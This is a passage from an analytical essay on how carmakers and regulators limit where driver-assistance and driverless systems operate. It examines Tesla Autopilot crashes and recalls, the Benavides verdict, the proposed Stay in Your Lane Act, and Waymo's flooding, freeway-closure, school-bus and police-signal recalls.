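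Much of the evidence concerns whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in that time. In one of the frontal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural road, almost exactly as in the Williston crash.

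The drivers in these crashes had mostly done what the car required. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed data in the earlier review, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers with a system that worked in a wide range of conditions and encouraged trust. It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and described Tesla as an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems.

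### A recall that left the roads open

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after discussing the findings with NHTSA. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to the wording Teslarati quotes, it also added checks on the driver when Autosteer is used outside controlled-access highways or is approaching traffic controls.

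With this update, Tesla varied how closely it checked the driver by type of road, but the system would still run on unsuitable roads. If the checks worked, they could reduce harm on those roads, since an attentive driver can brake for a crossing lorry.

On the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Hawkins, in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*, reported at least 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. That number alone is not enough to judge the remedy, because some crashes would be expected even with a good one, and the crash rate depends on how far the cars had driven.

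A more telling problem was that part of the remedy was optional, which made it least likely to reach the drivers who most needed it. This part let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever instead of two, to reduce confusion about which functions were on. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA noted that the setting was off by default on cars already on the road, that drivers could switch it on and off at will, and that the agency's testers had changed it while driving.

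### Systems that work only on mapped roads

Other carmakers enforce limits on where their systems operate. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but most such systems work only on roads engineers have mapped in advance, according to a summary by Senator Edward Markey's office quoted in *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*. If a driver turns onto an unmapped country road, the hands-free function is unavailable, whatever the driver thinks of the conditions.

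As far as road type is concerned, this should reduce *e*, the share of driving outside the domain, to almost nothing. There is some evidence that the choice of road affects how well these systems perform. The American Automobile Association tested four Level 2 systems in 2018, including Tesla's, and the NTSB reports that they did best on open freeways. They had more trouble in moderate traffic and where the road layout changed, and most could not stay in their lane on curved stretches. But the test measured the systems' ability and did not measure crashes.

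There seems to be no good public evidence on whether the restriction lowers crash rates. NHTSA had data from Tesla and its competitors but chose not to rely on a simple comparison. Tesla's cars report many serious crashes automatically, while most other makers learn of crashes mainly through customer claims, and a maker with better reporting will appear to have more crashes. Super Cruise also differs from the old Autopilot in using a camera to track the driver's head. Even if its crash rate were lower, researchers would have to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the camera.

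Ford's experience shows that the map is not enough. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords running BlueCruise on interstate highways hit stationary cars, killing three people. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's own touchscreen. The monitoring camera did not stop this, because a brief glance at the road reset its warning timer.

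In Philadelphia, the car was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and the driver was impaired and probably using her phone. BlueCruise had stayed on in the roadworks, at a speed that made the car's collision warning and automatic brakes less likely to help. The NTSB has since asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum operating speeds according to what a system can do. This would add a speed boundary to the domain, which a car could enforce as easily as a geographic one.

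### Whether the driver should decide

The definition of Level 2 partly supports Tesla's reply, because the driver is still driving. A driver can also see things that no map contains, such as an empty road with perfect markings or a freeway covered in standing water. Drivers already decide for themselves where to use ordinary cruise control.

The reply is weak because it depends on the driver staying attentive. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it works well for long periods. Choosing a suitable road is easier than watching one for an hour, because the driver can do it once and without hurry. But the driver has to know where the boundary is, and every uneventful trip outside it makes the manual's warning seem overcautious. A doctor who uses a device off-label at least normally knows it, and is considering a particular patient's needs.

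NHTSA holds that a product can be defective even if drivers misuse it, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable. On that view, the driver and the maker can both be responsible. The cost of a safeguard also matters, and here it was low because Tesla's cars could already identify the type of road.

In a 2018 post reproduced in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*, Musk wrote that Tesla's cars were about four times better than average on safety. Even if this was accurate, it compared Tesla's cars with all others, which differ in age, equipment and drivers. It did not isolate the effect of Autopilot, let alone of using it on unsuitable roads.

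Comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, and Autopilot makes no difference to either. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of miles without Autopilot are on freeways, the rate without it is 3.1. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe only because more of its miles are on freeways.

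Differences in which crashes are counted can also distort comparisons. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives automatic data mostly for crashes in which airbags or similar devices go off, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off airbags. Tesla usually bases its published rates on these more severe crashes. Comparing those rates with a rate for all police-reported crashes would make Autopilot look more than five times safer for that reason alone.

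None of this proves that wide use is harmful. Suppose that drivers on a rural highway have two crashes per million miles without Autopilot, 1.5 with Autopilot when they pay attention, and eight with Autopilot when they don't. Autopilot then reduces crashes if drivers are inattentive for less than about 7.7% of the miles, and increases them above that share. These figures are invented, and we would need the real ones to know whether confining Autopilot to freeways increases or reduces deaths.

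Tesla is in the best position to supply these figures, since it collects data on how and where people use the system. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require makers to report the miles driven with such systems on, as well as the crashes. To answer this question, makers would also have to break down both figures by road type. A company that wants to show that its system is safe on every road has a good reason to publish them.

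### The Benavides verdict

A jury has since considered how to divide responsibility for a crash involving Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A road with such a junction does not fit the manual's description of roads with entry and exit ramps.

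In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

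Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would expand product liability into a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". That argument is open to question if it extends to limits on where a system works, because five other carmakers had told the NTSB that they were acting on its recommendation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. If it doesn't, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

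If the verdict stands, makers will have a strong financial reason to enforce their own limits on where drivers should use the system. They could also respond by removing those limits from the manual.

### Full Self-Driving and the Stay in Your Lane Act

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still driver assistance, but it has almost no limits on road type. Customers can use it on city streets and in residential areas as well as on freeways. Because the domain excludes so few roads, the main question is how well the system and its driver cope inside it. Weather and light can still exceed what the system can handle. ArcaMax reported in spring 2026 that NHTSA was investigating the system's performance in low visibility after several crashes, one of them fatal.

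Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in December 2025 that would make enforcement a legal duty. The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025) covers any system that steers and controls speed together for a sustained period, which includes Level 2. Each maker would have to define its system's ODD, send the definition to NHTSA, publish it on the maker's website, and ensure that the system does not operate outside the ODD. A maker that failed to comply could face civil penalties.

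The maker would still set the boundary, and the bill does not require NHTSA to approve it. Tesla could declare that Full Self-Driving is designed for every public road. But the bill defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is designed to function safely, and defines "safely" as presenting "no more than an inconsequential risk". Tesla would therefore be claiming that the system is designed to function safely on every public road, and NHTSA could challenge that claim after a series of crashes.

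The bill does not specify whether to judge the risk with an attentive driver or a typical one. Tesla could therefore repeat its argument about Autopilot, since almost any road looks safer if the driver is always ready to brake. The duty is also harder to meet for weather than for roads, because a car can look up the type of road on a map but must reliably detect heavy rain or ice to keep its system from operating in them.

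The bill was still with the Senate's commerce committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act*, and The Lobby News' *Stay in Your Lane Act* listed no companion bill in the House of Representatives in April. Unless Congress passes the bill, each maker can still choose whether to build its limits into the car or only tell the driver to follow them.

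## Waymo on closed freeways and flooded roads

A driverless taxi has no driver to keep it inside its operating domain, so the company that runs it has to do so. Waymo repeatedly failed to do this in 2026. In April one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas, and between April and November its cars entered closed sections of freeway at least 24 times. Waymo usually responded first by narrowing the domain.

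Texas requires companies to register and to make emergency plans with local police, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) goes further and approves the operational design domain (ODD). In November 2025, it approved an expansion of Waymo's ODD to areas including San Diego and Sacramento, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records.

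### California's permits

In California, a company first tests its cars with a safety driver on board, then without one, and can then apply to deploy them commercially. Rules the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the miles that qualify a company for driverless testing to come from roads throughout the ODD, so a company that wants to serve a whole city cannot collect them all in one quiet suburb. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, but only six that had received one to test without a driver and three that had received one to deploy driverless cars.

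The company must also describe its safety case at each stage, including its testing methods and its evidence on risks specific to artificial intelligence. It may explain how the tests deal with dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. Before driverless testing, the description must also cover the ODD and remote assistance, including the average and longest delays on the connection. The DMV asks how the evidence supports the case but does not require all of the evidence, which it says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may consult outside experts, but an official could still approve a well-argued summary without seeing a weakness in the underlying tests.

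The rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, for instance around a burning building. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the zone. People at the scene, rather than the car's software, therefore have to recognise the boundary. Such a zone is less useful for a hazard that appears suddenly on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

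When public safety requires it, the California DMV can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many cars it operates, without suspending the whole permit. The DMV does not have to wait until somebody is hurt, because it defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless operations are restricted or stopped before an investigation can be completed.

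When a driverless car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), its software normally has to detect this for the car to fall back. California's rules also allow a remote assistant to alert the car that it needs to fall back, but the assistant must first know that something is wrong.

### Approval in stages, as for drugs

In *Regulating Autonomous Systems* (2017), the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed approving autonomous vehicles in stages, much as regulators approve drugs. They thought fixed performance standards were a poor fit because a vehicle's performance depends on its surroundings, and nobody can list every setting in advance. Developers would start with simulations and closed tests, move on to limited use in restricted settings, and expand as the evidence grew. Monitoring would continue after approval.

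California's system is broadly similar, but its mileage requirement provides much weaker evidence than a drug trial. A trial compares outcomes between patients who do and don't receive the drug, whereas the mileage requirement only ensures that the cars have been on the road. Etzioni and Etzioni cited a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles on American roads, or about one every 1.3 million miles. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have roughly a 68% chance of completing 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. The miles can expose common faults, but most of the evidence about rare ones has to come from the safety case.

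Unlike a drug, a vehicle's software can also change after testing. In June 2026, Waymo updated the software on all its driverless freeway cars within two weeks. An update can correct one fault and introduce another, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Monitoring after approval, which Danks and London wanted anyway, therefore matters more for vehicles than for drugs.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

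On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on, according to the report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio reports that the water washed the car off the road. Nobody was hurt.

The software had detected the hazard, so better sensors might not have prevented this. The earlier model of risk counts an exit from the domain as caught only if the system both detects it and acts on it. Here the system slowed down, which was an inadequate response to the water.

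Slowing down and continuing is usually right for a puddle, so the software had to judge how deep the water might be and how much risk of error was acceptable. Waymo said the defect affected faster roads, where its cars might slow but not stop. The NHTSA filing does not give a cause, but one possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

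The interim limits used weather and location as substitutes for deep water, the hazard Waymo wanted to exclude. A company can check a forecast and a map before it sends a car out, so the car does not have to judge the depth of the water when it gets there. But the substitute never matches the hazard exactly. A limit on low-lying roads during storms would exclude many roads that stay passable, and it would miss flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

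In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the April limits were too narrow, although they were aimed at faster roads and some of the flooded streets may have been slower. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and it opened its San Antonio service to everyone using its app. Waymo's statement doesn't prove that the fix works, and a dry autumn would provide little evidence either way.

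### Freeway closures from April to November

Waymo's taxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Highway authorities had planned these closures. According to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

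On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where road crews were working. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. For example, if a car ahead brakes suddenly, software that gives cones too little weight may steer through a gap between them to avoid it. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in an incident that month, who said he thought he and his fiancée were going to die when their taxi sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

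Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software gave roadworks more priority, and was meant to recognise them better and to slow the car when it might already be among them. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures sooner and to let remote assistants do more once a car had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the software.

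*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* says the lanes were closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo restricted the cars' operation to make such entries less likely. Three days later, three more cars drove into roadworks marked with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

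According to Rivers, another incident happened the next day on Interstate 280. Police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

Waymo tightened its limits again on 10 and 11 November. On 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective action in the spring. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

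On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, alongside another recall over police hand signals. The only remedy for the closed lanes so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The cars were still off freeways when Texas Public Radio reported on the service on 1 December.

These dates do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rates are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin by the autumn. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the software may have cut entries per mile by more than half. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

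### Why a closure makes a bad boundary

Tesla could have used a map to confine Autopilot to freeways, because a road's ramps rarely change from week to week. A lane closure, however, may last only one night. If it is missing from the map, the car has to recognise it from cones, signs and parked lorries. The car needs the same perception to drive safely past the roadworks, so when that perception fails, it can neither cope with the situation nor detect that it is outside its domain.

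In the earlier model, *d* is the chance of catching an exit from the domain, and *b* is the rate of harm outside the domain when the system misses the exit. The model treats the two as separate numbers, but here the same software failure can affect both. A car that misses one cone because of glare may brake for the next, but one whose software has failed to recognise the whole closure may drive on at full speed towards the crew. The exits that the software misses are therefore likely to be among the more dangerous ones.

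A list of planned closures helps because it does not depend on the cameras. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet encounters 1,000 closures and its software recognises 90% of them. Without a list, cars would enter 100. Now suppose that 700 of the closures are planned, that a list warns the cars of 90% of those, and that the list and the cameras fail independently. The cars would enter seven of the planned closures and 30 of the others, or 37 in all. A perfect list would reduce the total only to 30. Any further improvement would have to come from the car's own perception or from keeping it off the road.

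Traffic breaks show the limits of any list, because police start them as needed and the closed section moves down the road with the patrol cars. There may be no cones, and every lane ahead may look empty. A human driver who has never heard of a traffic break still understands that police weaving across the lanes with their lights on do not want anyone to pass. This is close to the kind of unforeseen situation that Wallach and Allen had in mind, although the car could have stayed behind the police without any moral theory if it had understood their intentions.

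Remote assistants can help after a car has entered a closure, if the software detects the closure or somebody outside the car notices. At 65 mph, the car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, which may be the whole length of a work site. The June update sensibly made cars slow down when the software detects possible roadworks. This gives more time to respond even if the detection is uncertain, but it doesn't help when the software detects no sign of roadworks.

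These difficulties explain why the restrictions kept getting broader. Waymo's limit of 6 November was meant to keep cars away from closures while still allowing them on freeways, but it failed within three days. The ban on all freeways is far broader than the hazard, but Waymo can enforce it with a map. A limit by time of day could be a compromise. If most lane closures happen at night, allowing freeway trips only in daylight would avoid most of them, and Waymo could enforce this with a clock. Cars could still encounter daytime traffic breaks and emergency closures.

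### No injuries and a low crash rate

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of the autumn. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* says no injuries or deaths were reported in the spring entries. This is some evidence that the entries were less dangerous than they looked. The cars may have avoided the workers and machines they met even though they did not recognise the closure.

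But 24 entries without an injury are too few to rule out a risk that nobody would accept beside a road crew. Even if each entry had carried a 12% chance of injuring somebody, all 24 would have passed without injury about one time in 20. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because the entries were not independent. Seven of them happened on one day in one region, perhaps in very similar conditions.

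Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles. It found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than would be expected from human drivers. Swiss Re supplied its own data on human drivers, but Waymo employees were among the authors, so the study was only partly independent. It also came out before Waymo's taxis started using freeways.

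Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate does not show how the cars compare with human drivers.

Even if the 95% figure is right, Waymo's cars could still have a serious problem at roadworks. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers would have 20 serious crashes and Waymo's cars would have one, but that each of the 24 entries had a 10% chance of causing another. On average the entries would add 2.4 crashes, bringing Waymo's total to 3.4, still 83% below the human figure. But about 70% of those crashes would come from a single fault, and many of the victims would be road workers, who had not chosen to ride in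 the cars.

Waymo's overall record suggests that the freeway ban could lead to injuries. People who would have taken a Waymo along the freeway may now drive themselves or hire a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, as they appear to be on city streets, some of these people will be injured in crashes as an unintended result of the ban. Waymo's freeway crash rate would help to estimate how many, but its overall crash rate is a poor substitute because most of its operating areas never had freeway service. The ban still allows Waymo to operate on surface streets, where it told CBS News it provides more than half a million trips a week.

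The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The rarer the failures must be, the more evidence Waymo needs. To show with 95% confidence that its software misses fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters in a row without a miss. It might take a long time to collect that many in ordinary driving, but Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake when the software fails to recognise the cones.

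## Waymo at school buses and police-controlled junctions

After Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways, they still drove on ordinary streets, where school buses stop and police officers direct traffic. A city taxi service could hardly exclude both situations from its operating domain. In both, a car can face conflicting demands. It should keep out of a bus's way, but it must also wait while children get on. It should enter a junction when the road looks clear, but not if an officer has told it to wait. Waymo has recalled its software over problems in both situations.

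### How a car that had stopped began to move

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and stay stopped. Many buses also swing out a stop sign on an arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how its cars came to break this rule:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. The software predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo had changed the prediction method in a release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September.
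3. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of the bus, or of another vehicle that should have priority.
4. An older feature of the software moved the car out of the way of such vehicles. The software put this aim ahead of waiting, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in cars passing stopped buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

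Waymo added that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while the cars passed a bus. That lowers the risk, but a car may have very little room to stop if a child steps out from in front of a bus. NHTSA began investigating after an incident in Atlanta. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car stopped on a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing near students who were getting off.

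### Austin asks for a stop at school hours

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, record vehicles that pass them illegally. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, Austin ISD, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five occurred after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

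The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This is a very simple domain restriction, because Waymo could have enforced it with a clock, regardless of what its software recognised.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, followed up on the request by asking Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Waymo refused the request. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

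The refusal was easier to defend in November than later, because the last cars received the update only on 17 November and some of the five violations may have involved cars without it. Every car had the update by 1 December, when one passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Sneed in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents and repeated its request.

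Whether the restriction would have protected children depends partly on how Waymo's cars compare with the drivers who would have replaced them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the rule.

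Raw counts of violations don't show whether Waymo's cars are less likely than human drivers to pass a stopped school bus. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Suppose that human drivers passed stopped buses 5,000 times and Waymo's cars passed them 20 times in the same period. Waymo's cars would be less likely to pass a given bus only if they accounted for more than about 0.4% of all encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed for this comparison.

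### Violations after the remedy

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own investigation in January 2026. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

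The cause given in the recall does not explain this incident. The car waited and its software requested the information it needed, but a person gave the wrong answer. A technical supervisor under German law could make the same mistake, because a remote human with good judgement can still get the facts wrong.

The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish what caused the incidents it had identified and whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of those incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

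The incidents after the November update show that it was not enough to keep the cars from passing buses. The update may still have had some effect, even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year of later reports to draw on. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the total isn't public, so outsiders cannot work out a rate for each period.

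Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires somebody to record the violation, and Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on chance sightings. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Even so, the statement is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where the buses have cameras. At the rate of 1.5 violations a week that the district reported in November 2025, there would have been about 30 in 20 weeks of school.

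### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed its other recall, 26E087, on 19 November 2026. It covers 4,488 vehicles and follows a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

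Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The officer's signal mattered because he could probably see, or at least knew about, traffic that the car could not detect. The signal still applied while a lorry stood between him and the car, as a human driver would normally assume without thinking.

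### Software fault, wrong priority or lack of understanding

These failures have three possible explanations. The software may not have worked as its designers intended. The designers may have ranked two aims in the wrong order. Or the software may have lacked the understanding of a situation that machine ethicists want machines to have. Waymo never wanted its cars to pass school buses, so all three explanations involve a mistake. It is therefore more useful to ask which part of the software would have to change than whether there was a mistake.

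Invented figures can show how a fault differs from a wrong priority. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 100 to passing the bus and 500 to blocking it. It multiplies the second penalty by the probability that the car is in the way, so the car drives on whenever that probability is above 20%. If the old prediction method gives 5%, the penalty for waiting is 25 and the car waits. If the new method gives 40%, the penalty rises to 200 and the car drives on.

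If engineers fixed only the prediction, the car would wait again, but it would still pass the bus whenever it really was in the way, for instance after stopping too close to the front bumper. They could instead forbid the software from weighing blocking the bus against passing it while the lights are flashing. The car would then wait even if the prediction was wrong. Engineers can test for this in a simulation by placing the car where it truly blocks the bus. If the car moves while the lights are flashing, the software has the wrong priority, and a better prediction won't fix that.

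Recall 25E084 is the most direct evidence that the software had a wrong priority. Faulty predictions triggered the behaviour, since the feature for clearing the way had existed before August without causing it. But Waymo's stated remedy was to stop the software from putting moving out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo also told NHTSA that a wrong priority may have caused the spring's freeway incidents.

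However, the filing is the company's own account, and it explains only some of the incidents. A district official told School Transportation News that some of the cars did not stop at all (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). A failure to detect the bus or its signals would explain those cases better than a wrong ranking. Dates could also rule out the new prediction method as the cause of some incidents, since it cannot have affected cars that passed a bus before Waymo installed the August release.

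NHTSA asked for much of the evidence needed to tell the explanations apart. For each incident, it wanted video, the paths the software planned, the movements it predicted for other road users, the role of remote assistance, and an explanation of the decision. If the records show that the software predicted the bus was about to pull out, that prediction was probably the cause, but if they show that it predicted the bus would stay put and the car went anyway, the cause must lie elsewhere.

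A lack of understanding is harder to test for. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman observes that a loading bus will not leave until it closes its door and turns off its signals, so a car has no reason to move out of its way. A driver who knows what the lights are for would see that stopping for the bus does not conflict with staying out of its way. But engineers could add a rule that a bus with flashing lights is not trying to leave, and a car that then waits may still not understand that the rule protects children.

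Better evidence would come from situations that the rule does not describe but its purpose covers. The stop arm might jam while children are crossing, or a teacher might hold back traffic with a raised hand. An electrical fault might leave an empty bus's lights flashing all afternoon. A machine that could work from the rule's purpose would wait in the first two cases and ask for help or find another route in the third. If Waymo's cars handled ordinary bus stops but kept failing in cases like these, the argument for something more than corrected rules would be much stronger. Handling these cases well would show a useful ability, though it might come from broad training rather than from anything Wallach and Allen would call moral sensitivity.

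The public account of the police case is consistent with all three explanations. The software may have dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, which would be a fault in its memory. It may have kept the instruction but given more weight to the apparently clear road. Or it may have had no way to represent that an instruction still applies after the person who gave it is out of sight. The car's records should show whether the instruction was still stored when the car moved.

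A simple rule would have covered this crash: a signal to stop holds until an officer gives another one. But officers may finish their work and leave without giving another signal, and a car that followed the rule literally would then wait at the junction indefinitely. Engineers could add a time limit, but if it is too short, the car will again move off while an officer is hidden behind a slow lorry. Human drivers solve this easily because they can tell that an officer walking back to his patrol car has stopped directing traffic.

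### What a restriction could have done

Keeping Waymo's cars off the road during the hours Austin proposed would have prevented most of the violations, whether the cause was a bad prediction, a wrong priority or a remote assistant's mistake. The incident of 12 January, for example, happened during those hours. Such a restriction can protect people before anybody knows what went wrong. But it would not have covered a bus on a midday school trip, and it would have applied for more than eight hours every school day. It would also have produced little evidence about when the cars could safely return.

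Koopman suggests that Waymo could have adopted narrower limits, either by putting safety drivers in the cars or by routing them away from buses whose positions appear in online tracking software. Rerouting would have disrupted passengers much less than a shutdown, but it relies on accurate positions, and the data might omit a late or replacement bus. He also suggests that states adopt something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to suspend operations or narrow its operational design domain (ODD). The company would then no longer make that decision alone, as Waymo did in Austin.

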